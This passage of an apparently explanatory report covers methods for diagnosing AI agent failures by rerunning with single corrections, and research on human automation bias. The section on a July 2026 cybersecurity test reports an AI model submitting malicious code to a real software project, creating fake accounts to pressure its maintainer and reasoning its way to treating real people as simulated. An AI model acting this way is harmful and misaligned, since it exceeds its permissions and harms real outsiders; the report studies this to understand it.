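The main cost is that the categories no longer match between systems. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues measured the overlap between the lists for six subject areas with the Jaccard index:

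J = codes in both lists / different codes in the two lists combined

The average overlap was 0.14, so two lists of 20 codes each would have about five codes in common. The overlap rose to 0.50 for general failures alone, such as looping, running out of context and using the wrong format.

A common list of failure categories lets researchers compare different systems directly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues used MAST's categories to compare two frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of system design and agent alignment, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. If each framework had its own codes, someone would first have to decide which codes meant the same thing. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives an example of two different-looking failures in which the agent finishes the computation but doesn't deliver the result. One agent analyses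 data but doesn't export the spreadsheet file, and the other queries a database but doesn't export the results in the requested format.

A company could keep its specific codes and group them under broad headings, such as the four stages plus memory, checking, stopping, coordination and scaffold. "Paid a superseded invoice" might come under analysis, and "retried the bank's server until the limit" under stopping. The company could then use the codes to repair each agent and the headings to compare its agents. Broad headings probably do little harm to performance. When Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared their three headings with a flat list of codes, the headings did better by 3.3 percentage points on one test and 1.7 on another, though both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

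## Testing a stage label by changing one thing and rerunning

The trace often isn't enough to confirm a stage label. If an investigator can restart the agent, they can check the label by correcting one thing at the suspect step and rerunning the agent to see whether the outcome changes.

### The steps of the test

1. Restore the state just before the suspect step, including the prompt, any stored memories, the model version and the condition of the tools. Use simulated versions of tools with lasting effects, such as bank transfers.
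2. Run the agent from there several times without changing anything, to find out how often it succeeds by luck.
3. Correct one stage and leave the rest to the agent.
4. Run the corrected version as many times as the unchanged one.
5. Subtract the unchanged success rate from the corrected one.

The correction depends on which stage the investigator suspects. For perception, the investigator supplies an accurate reading of the input without commenting on its meaning. For analysis, they leave the input unchanged and state the correct interpretation. For decision, they supply a better plan or choice. For action, they rewrite the tool call to match what the agent had decided to do.

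The action correction has to do no more than make the call match the agent's decision. Writing the right amount into a payment request would fix almost any failed payment, whatever had caused the mistake. In the invoice run, the call already matched the agent's decision, so the investigator can reject an action label without rerunning anything.

Late corrections can make up for early errors, so early corrections are easier to interpret. If a clean reading is enough for success, the agent's analysis, decision and action were good enough once it had the right input. If it makes no difference, perception may not have been the problem, a later stage may also be failing, or the agent may have ignored the new text.

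The result means little without the unchanged runs in step 2. An agent that succeeds in 20% of unchanged reruns has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. An investigator who made an irrelevant edit and reran the agent up to three times, stopping at the first success, would therefore confirm a wrong label about half the time.

### DoVer's edits to failed runs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated a form of this test for groups of agents. They doubted that anyone could reliably find the decisive step by reading a trace. They reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and judged the annotated step uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.

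DoVer splits a trace into these attempts and has a language model propose a faulty step in each. It then rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the lead agent to another agent, restores the state from just before the edit, and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times. The published Who&When logs contained too little information to restart a run, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step.

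A hypothesis counted as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns, the hypothesis was partially validated if those reruns got substantially further through the task, and refuted if they didn't. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
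|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Of the 234 hypotheses, 123 (53%) were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one run, DoVer instructed a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues later added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs. DoVer then solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

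Refuting an explanation can be more informative than confirming one. DoVer proposed that one run had failed because an agent couldn't find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When the agent was told to open the file, it did so and the run still failed, which ruled out that explanation.

The validated hypotheses are less secure, because the rule counts only edited runs. If unedited reruns of a task succeed 20% of the time, at least two of three such reruns will succeed about 10% of the time. The problem could be larger in Ma and colleagues' test on maths problems, where 49% of edited reruns succeeded. The agents had failed only 214 of the 2,400 problems on the first run, so some of those failures may have been bad luck that an unedited rerun would have fixed.

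DoVer also tests steps rather than stages. Its edits to plans and instructions mostly change decisions, but a rewritten instruction can supply a fact that an agent had missed. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each fix the same run, so a successful edit identifies one way to repair the run, and there may be others.

### Better plans and longer reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, changed only the plan. They used 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. Each model wrote a plan and carried it out, then revised the plan after one round of criticism and carried out the new version with the same tools and settings.

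| Model | Correct plans, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Rewards rose, so poor plans had caused some of the failures, but rewards rose much less than plan quality did. The maximum reward is 1, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 0.69 means that it fully succeeded on at most 69% of tasks. Since 83.5% of its revised plans were correct, it had a correct plan but did not fully succeed on at least 14.5% of tasks, or 29 of the 200. For the other two models, the same calculation gives minimums of five and three tasks.

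Sun and colleagues suggest that good plans with poor results can point to a problem in execution. Execution here means everything after the plan, including reading and interpreting the tools' replies, so it is much broader than the action stage. An agent that has a perfect plan but misreads a customer's record at step 9 has made a perception error. The gap between plan quality and reward may also be overstated, because a language model graded the plans using the same criteria that had guided the revisions.

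Another possible change is to let the model reason longer about the same input. If it has misread a picture, thinking longer about the misreading may not help. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) found evidence of this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those errors than with text.

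The 73% applies to an unusual set of questions, which Kelly and colleagues built from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers to a different set of visual tasks and attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to inferring what the picture did not show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of visual tasks that people find easy, warns that failures on such tasks show gaps in ability but do not establish what causes them. The weak effect of extra reasoning is therefore better evidence for a perception problem than the 73% alone, because it comes from changing the amount of reasoning.

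If an agent doesn't improve with more reasoning, that doesn't prove perception was at fault, because extra reasoning can introduce new mistakes, which may hide any benefit. When Sun and colleagues had six models criticise and revise their own work using a list of error types, all six wrote better complete plans. But when the task was to choose the next action, five did slightly or substantially worse and the sixth stayed the same.

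### Twenty runs of the invoice

Suppose the saved prompt shows that the scanned correction reached the agent as an image. The company restarts the agent just before step 3, where it noted £4,180 as the amount due. It uses a simulated bank and a scripted clerk who gives the right amount if asked, and counts a run as correct if the agent pays £1,480. These results are invented:

| Change | Correct runs | Gain over no change | 95% interval for the gain |
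|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 (20%) | – | – |
| Supply the correction as text | 15 of 20 (75%) | 55 points | 29 to 81 |
| State that the correction replaces the original | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70 points | 48 to 92 |
| Require the agent to ask before paying | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75 points | 55 to 95 |

The intervals show how uncertain the gains are after only 20 runs each. If p₁ is the success rate with a change, p₀ the rate without one and n the number of runs of each, the interval is

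(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

For the text version, that is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.132, or 55 ± 26 points. The formula is rough for small samples. Newcombe's method suits them better and gives 24 to 73 points. By either method, all three changes clearly help.

The results don't show which change helps most. The agent's success rate was 20 points higher when it was required to ask than when it was given the text, but the interval for that difference runs from −1 to 41, so the two changes could be equally good. The company would need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 75% and 90%.

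More runs would still not show what share of the failures each stage caused, because different changes can fix the same failure. The three changes produced 11, 14 and 15 more correct runs than the unchanged version. These gains add up to 40, but the unchanged version failed only 16 times, so some of them overlap.

Each change may also affect more than one stage. The text version makes the figure readable and may also make the words "corrected invoice" easier to notice, which helps the agent interpret the figure. Stating that the correction replaces the original could make the agent look more closely at the scan, which would improve its perception. Asking the clerk works even if the agent has missed the correction. The 19 correct runs are a good reason to adopt the rule about asking, but they don't show that the decision stage caused the original mistake.

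In the five text runs that still failed, the agent had a readable figure of £1,480 and did not pay it, so a perception label can't fully explain those failures. The company could also rerun the task with both the text and the statement that the correction replaces the original. If nearly all of those runs succeeded, some failures probably required both repairs.

Another test is to stop the agent at step 3 and ask it what the second document says. A correct answer would show that the model can read the scan, but the question might have drawn its attention to a figure it would otherwise have overlooked. The model also may not act on its answer when it returns to the task.

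### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise. The models had live internet access, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

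Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests an analysis failure, since attacking a character in an exercise might be reasonable. If it knew the maintainer was a real outsider and attacked anyway, the failure was in decision. AISI's researchers said in August that they didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

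Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the first explanation by correcting the model's information. They took the scaffold's summary of the run until just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added clarifications to it. Some said that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and others said that the agent was on the real internet. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran the model 25 times with each. A simulator produced the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs from the same point, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

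When given about four clarifications and asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But the clarifications did not lower its attack rate. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which would be unlikely if its true rate were below about 86%. A run counted as continuing if the model either prepared or attempted an attack.

The attack rate fell only after Järviniemi and colleagues added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Like the rule about asking the clerk, a ban can work whether the model misunderstood the situation or understood it and chose badly, so the drop doesn't identify the stage that failed. It does show that the ban prevented attacks far better than adding facts did.

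The steady attack rate is evidence for a decision label. If missing information about the maintainer had been the only cause, supplying it should have reduced the attacks. Mythos 5's reasons for holding back in other tests also support that label. Järviniemi and colleagues ran it through 100 other simulated exercises, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the remaining runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm or the limits of the task.

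But the clarifications corrected the information given to the model, not necessarily its analysis. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated on grounds that prove nothing. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. When the researchers had it investigate whether the maintainer was real, it concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded the opposite. So the model may have kept misinterpreting the situation during the task, even if it answered correctly when asked separately.

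Mythos 5 also changed its interpretation as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers questioned it after every turn, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The tools' replies don't seem to explain this, since a second model judged them to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

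Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that would let it finish the task. If they are right, analysis and decision can't be tested as separate steps, because the model's commitment to an action shapes the interpretation that should have guided it. An investigator asking the four labelling questions in order would stop at the wrong interpretation and label the failure as analysis, even though the model's choice of action partly produced that interpretation. Anthropic reached a similar mixed diagnosis of separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, finding both biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and a reckless willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task.

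Other models besides Mythos 5 also show a gap between answers and behaviour, but its size depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they had said yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

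The replays don't test how much misleading words in the summary contributed to the original failure, or why Mythos 5 adopted its plan. Before adding any clarifications, the researchers had replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones, so every version of the test started from better information than Mythos 5 had in July. The restart also came after the model had chosen its target, and the summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the replays show how hard it was to make Mythos 5 abandon a plan already under way. Finding out why it adopted the plan would require restarting the run from before it first considered the maintainer.

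## How people miss errors when different stages are automated

An agent's mistake causes harm only if nobody catches it in time. The company in the invoice case now has a clerk approve each payment, so another overpayment would happen only if the agent made a mistake and the clerk missed it. Researchers studied how people miss machines' errors long before AI agents existed, mostly with pilots, air traffic controllers and students in simulators. Some experiments compare people whose machine only interprets a situation with people whose machine also tells them what to do.

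### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Checking less isn't always a mistake. Suppose an agent gets the amount wrong on one invoice in 100, each error costs £2,700, and a careful check catches every error. Each check then saves £27 on average, so it is worth doing if it takes a few minutes and probably not if it takes half a day. A clerk needs to know the error rate to judge this, and it is hard to learn from experience. At one error in 100, a clerk who carefully checks 50 invoices has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

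Attention then moves elsewhere. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a model that predicts where operators look from four influences:

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is how hard it is to move one's attention to it. Expectancy is how often something new appears there, and value is how much the display matters to the task. When automation is reliable, the displays people would use to check it rarely show a problem, so expectancy falls even though their value stays the same. The original documents matter a great deal to the clerk's task, but they are out of sight, take effort to open and haven't revealed an agent error in months, while the clerk's other work usually has something new in it.

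People don't necessarily do their other work better when more of a task is automated. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulator while watching a set of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they released the weapon themselves. Under full automation, they had to report afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so they had to monitor the computer instead of releasing the weapon.

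Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In both cases, people rely on the system's output instead of looking for evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to AI systems and warns that the bias can erode people's control over them.

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the clerk does by approving a proposed payment of £4,180 without opening the mailbox. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. If the agent is supposed to flag conflicting documents but misses the correction and flags nothing, a clerk who relies on the flags has no reason to look for a conflict.

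### Wrong information compared with wrong recommendations

In a typical experiment, one group gets a status display or a diagnosis, which automates perception or analysis. Another group gets a recommended action, which automates part of the decision stage. A third group often works without an aid, to show how often people get the difficult cases wrong on their own. The aid is usually right, and the researchers compare how the groups perform on the few cases where it is wrong.

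*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested 27 pilots, in three groups of nine, on 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, and the two call for different responses. One group had a status display showing where the ice was, another had a command display showing what to do about it, and the third had no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups handled the ice worse than the pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. The pilots could have noticed the errors, since the feel of the aircraft contradicted the displays, but many followed the advice anyway.

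Crocoll and Coury had reported a similar result in 1990 for people identifying aircraft in an air-defence task, where wrong advice harmed performance more when it came as a recommendation than as status information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared more levels of automation in a command-and-control task, using one aid that only organised information and three that supported the decision to different degrees. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, all the aids made decisions less accurate than unaided ones when the advice was wrong, and accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best option.

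*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (Li, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison to automated action. In the study, 36 people had to move a simulated robotic arm to a target without hitting anything, which is hard because the operator has to combine several camera views. Some participants steered by hand along an orange line that marked the recommended path, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked, the system received the wrong coordinates on the seventh trial, and the line led into a table. A warning that should have sounded near hazards also failed.

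When the coordinates were correct, people performed best with the autopilot and next best with the line. When the coordinates were wrong, the line did little harm compared with fully manual control, but the autopilot made collisions and entries into forbidden areas more common. Both groups had the same misleading line and could have seen the table on the cameras, but only the people steering by hand had to keep looking at the arm.

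Manzey and colleagues found a different pattern. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which could develop nine kinds of fault in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. When an alarm went off, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair, while logging carbon dioxide readings and responding to a signal on the screen. One group worked unaided, and each of the other three had a different aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

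| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosed it and recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosed it, recommended actions and carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (36%) |

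A wrong diagnosis misled many students who would probably have found the fault by themselves, and automating later stages didn't make this worse. But the highest and lowest rates among the aided groups differ by only two people, so automating later stages could still have a real effect in either direction.

The task may also explain why the recommendation did no extra harm. Once a student accepted that a valve was leaking, the choice of repair was nearly settled, even if the aid had given only a diagnosis. The pilots with a status display still had to work out how to fly with ice on the tail. Handling an invoice is more like repairing the valve. An agent that reports "the company owes this supplier £4,180" automates only analysis, but the clerk will probably treat the report as an instruction to pay.

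Automating later stages did affect how the students checked diagnoses. They could verify each one by opening the gauges and graphs for tanks and valves, and on average they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. For the most complicated faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out repairs skipped more of these tests than the others did, although they opened most of the necessary readings. They never had to control the system after ordering a repair, and they seem to have stopped controlling it during their checks too.

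Some of the decline in checking saved effort at little risk. Over time, the students in every group opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but they kept opening most of the ones they needed to confirm the diagnosis. Counting every unopened reading as complacency would therefore overstate the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in a pooled analysis included anyone other than students, and they argue that the results shouldn't be applied to complex workplaces. The pilots in the icing study are one of the exceptions. The students had trained for hours rather than years, so they may have had less reason than experienced operators to trust their own judgement over the machine's. But experienced operators have also had longer to get used to relying on a machine that works.

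### Why a recommendation can be harder to question

A person who is given only a status display has to choose the action themselves, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit. A pilot told that there is ice on the wings has to think about what the aircraft should be doing if that were true. The pilot can follow a recommendation to "increase speed" without thinking about this. Checking the recommendation also takes more work, because the pilot has to reconstruct both the diagnosis and the reasons for choosing that response.

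Wickens attributes part of the problem to memory. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who chose the recent actions therefore understands the current situation better than someone who watched a machine choose them. The robotic arm results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the autopilot also changed where people had to look.

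A single recommendation also leaves out the alternatives. A collision warning to "climb" doesn't remind the pilot that there is a choice, as "climb or turn left" would. If the payment agent had shown the clerk two possible amounts, £4,180 and £1,480, the clerk would at least have known to ask which was right.

But more automation doesn't always reduce checking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which used much the same spacecraft task. One aid recommended repairs, and a more automated one carried them out unless the participant vetoed them in time. Participants with the more automated aid spent longer checking the diagnoses. They may have taken more care because the machine was about to act, but they also had a fixed interval in which they could do little else. In the 2012 experiment, participants could agree at once, and those with the most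 automated aid agreed fastest.

### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

People can check the right information and still miss an error. In the 2012 experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped some of those readings.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when the readings didn't match the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They kept checking the readings but seem to have stopped taking in what they saw.

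To test this, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated of the three aids. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

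People can therefore accept wrong advice in three ways. They may not check it fully, may look at the evidence without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and trust the machine anyway. The third was the rarest here, although it is what many people imagine when they hear "automation bias". The exact proportions are uncertain because there were only 11 errors to classify.

A company's log of opened files would show whether the clerk opened the correction, but it couldn't distinguish a careful check from one where the clerk opened both documents and approved £4,180 out of habit. Time spent on the documents would be a better clue, as it was for the students, but only when compared with the same clerk's usual pace. A clerk could easily meet a fixed minimum viewing time without reading anything.

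### When automating an early stage is more dangerous

In these experiments comparing status displays with recommendations, people with a wrong status display still had other evidence. The pilots could feel the aircraft, the operators of the robotic arm had their cameras, and the spacecraft students could open the gauges. The results show how often people use contrary evidence when it is available, but provide little evidence about systems that take it away. They therefore don't establish that automating perception or analysis is always safer than automating decisions.

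A filter can do that, like the ward monitor that hides the readings it classifies as normal. Wickens gives the example of a cockpit collision display that shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. If the display picks the wrong aircraft, even careful study of the screen may not reveal the mistake. The pilot could more easily catch a wrong instruction to climb if the display still showed all the traffic.

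Suppose two payment agents each make a mistake on two of every 100 invoices. The first shows the clerk every document and sometimes recommends the wrong amount. The second reads the mailbox, passes on only the documents it considers relevant, and sometimes leaves out a correction. The aided students caught wrong diagnoses 24 times out of 42. If the clerk catches wrong recommendations at the same rate, about 0.9 errors per 100 invoices will get through with the first agent. With the second, both errors will get through unless the clerk searches the mailbox independently. The first agent automates a later stage, but the clerk has a better chance of correcting its errors.

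Experiments on air traffic control provide some evidence about automation that overlooks things. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting courses. Reliable automation helped them detect conflicts better and sooner than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It tended to fall further when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though this difference was only marginal. A miss gives controllers no prompt to check, whereas a false alarm directs them to two aircraft to examine.

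An aid that only indicates whether two aircraft will come too close can cause errors of both kinds. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people using such an aid were more accurate than unaided people when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The study used a computational model to distinguish between people adding the aid's output to their own evidence and letting it trigger their response more or less directly. People can use the same output either way, so its stage in the four-stage model doesn't determine how much of the decision they have handed over.

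### What helps people catch errors

A warning alone is weak protection against an aid's errors. In both spacecraft experiments, the researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, between 36% and 50% of the aided students still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Experiencing a failure worked better. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end.

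| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail earlier cut the students' error rate by about three-quarters. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only seven people, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Almost all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the earlier failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. This may be chance, or the effect of seeing the failure may have begun to fade.

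The lesson seems to have lasted at least for the session. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped after the failure and slowly recovered as it continued to work, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. How much people say they trust a system is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check it. The experiment doesn't show whether a failure in training would still help months later, or whether seeing one kind of error prepares people for a different one.

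Showing people the underlying evidence can also help, particularly if they couldn't otherwise see it. Wickens reports research by Trapsilawati and colleagues with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, such as telling one to climb. After giving only good recommendations for a period, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes conflicts in altitude hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitudes and the recommended path.

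Controllers without the side view resolved far fewer conflicts when the aid first failed than when it was right. The side view removed much of that loss, slightly improved controllers' performance when the aid was right, and helped them answer questions about the positions of the aircraft. Adding it didn't sacrifice any of the aid's benefit, as reducing the level of automation would have. However, the comparison combined two experiments and didn't test the failure of an aid that only assessed the situation.

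The side view supplied missing information in a way that made the conflict easy to see. A link to a folder of documents would be much less effective. The spacecraft students already had access to every reading, and most of those misled in the first experiment had opened all the ones they needed. The ease of checking also matters. The students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that took two readings to confirm, but 91.1% for those that also required adjustments to the system. For the payment agent, this favours showing the two amounts side by side over asking the clerk to search for them.

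The order in which people see the evidence and the advice may matter too. Another study from the Technical University of Berlin, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found that an aid could reduce the harmful effect of time pressure on people's decisions, but only if they made their own assessment before seeing its advice. The clerk could likewise enter the amount due from the documents before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and it only works if the documents include the correction. It also wouldn't guarantee a better result than the agent would get alone. In that study, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid did by itself, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

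## Better routine performance against worse recovery from failure

Experiments on individual aids have given conflicting results on whether automating a later stage leaves people worse off when the machine fails. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments. They expected people with more automation to perform better while it works and worse when it fails, a trade-off they called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls farther.

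Even a real trade-off wouldn't always be a reason to automate less. Suppose a more automated payment agent saves a clerk five minutes on every invoice it handles correctly, but adds three hours to the clerk's work whenever it fails. With one failure in 100 invoices, the clerk saves 495 minutes and loses 180. With three, the clerk saves 485 and loses 540.

### What the 18 experiments found

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and then by each outcome, such as speed or accuracy. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

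Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, by comparing the conditions in pairs:

τ = (C − D) / √[N × (N − T)]

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, N is the total number of pairs, and T is the number tied on the outcome. An experiment with four conditions, one with no aid and three with different aids, has six pairs. If two of the aids tie and the other five pairs follow the order of automation, tau is 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91, which is the value for routine performance in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment.

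A tau of +1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time. Without ties, a tau of 0.51 would mean that about 75% of pairs were in the same order and 25% in opposite orders. It doesn't mean that performance improved by 51%. Gains of one second and one minute count equally if both are statistically significant, and a small experiment may score 0 because it had too few participants to detect a real difference.

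Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus, giving every experiment the same weight:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Positive / about zero / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | +0.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −0.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Routine performance, other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Return-to-manual performance, other tasks | 3 | 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
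| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. Return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task when they must take over after the automation fails, tended to fall as automation increased. The average effect was significantly below zero (p = 0.03), but it comes from only nine experiments.

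The other two results are weaker. The drop in situation awareness was only just significant. The average tau for workload was negative, which means that people found the work easier, but it was not significant. Its t statistic of −1.28 falls short of the critical value of −1.36 given in the same table.

Onnasch and colleagues also concluded that every degree of automation had some drawback. Earlier researchers had recommended medium levels to gain most of the benefit while keeping people involved. The pooled results showed no such optimum, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

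### The boundary between analysis and decision

The meta-analysis is best known for claiming that the trade-off gets much steeper when automation goes from only informing people to also selecting actions for them. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and in those six the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine chooses for them, because choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation.

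The −0.90 comes from only two experiments. The table of individual results has a return-to-manual value for just two of the six, −0.82 for Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiment and −1 for one that the same three researchers published in 2011. Their average is −0.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The other four experiments contribute nothing to it. (The +0.68 doesn't quite match the table either, since the six routine values average 0.74, but that discrepancy makes no difference to the argument.)

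Two experiments by one team can suggest a boundary, but they aren't enough to establish it. They also account for much of the overall result. The other seven return-to-manual values average −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero on the same statistical test.

The −0.90 figure does not include some of the evidence for the boundary. In the icing and aircraft-identification experiments, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. Both experiments are among the six, but the table includes only their routine results. These experiments support a boundary for wrong advice, whereas the −0.90 figure is about people taking over after the automation has stopped.

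Losing a machine's help and being misled by it can give different results even in the same experiment. In Manzey and colleagues' study, students did worse after losing a more automated aid, which accounts for the −0.82, but the share who followed a wrong diagnosis did not rise steadily with automation. An average for "failure" can therefore hide this difference.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

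In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning used data from a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator to test whether the lumberjack effect holds for professionals. Eight crews of three licensed operators followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, with help from a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

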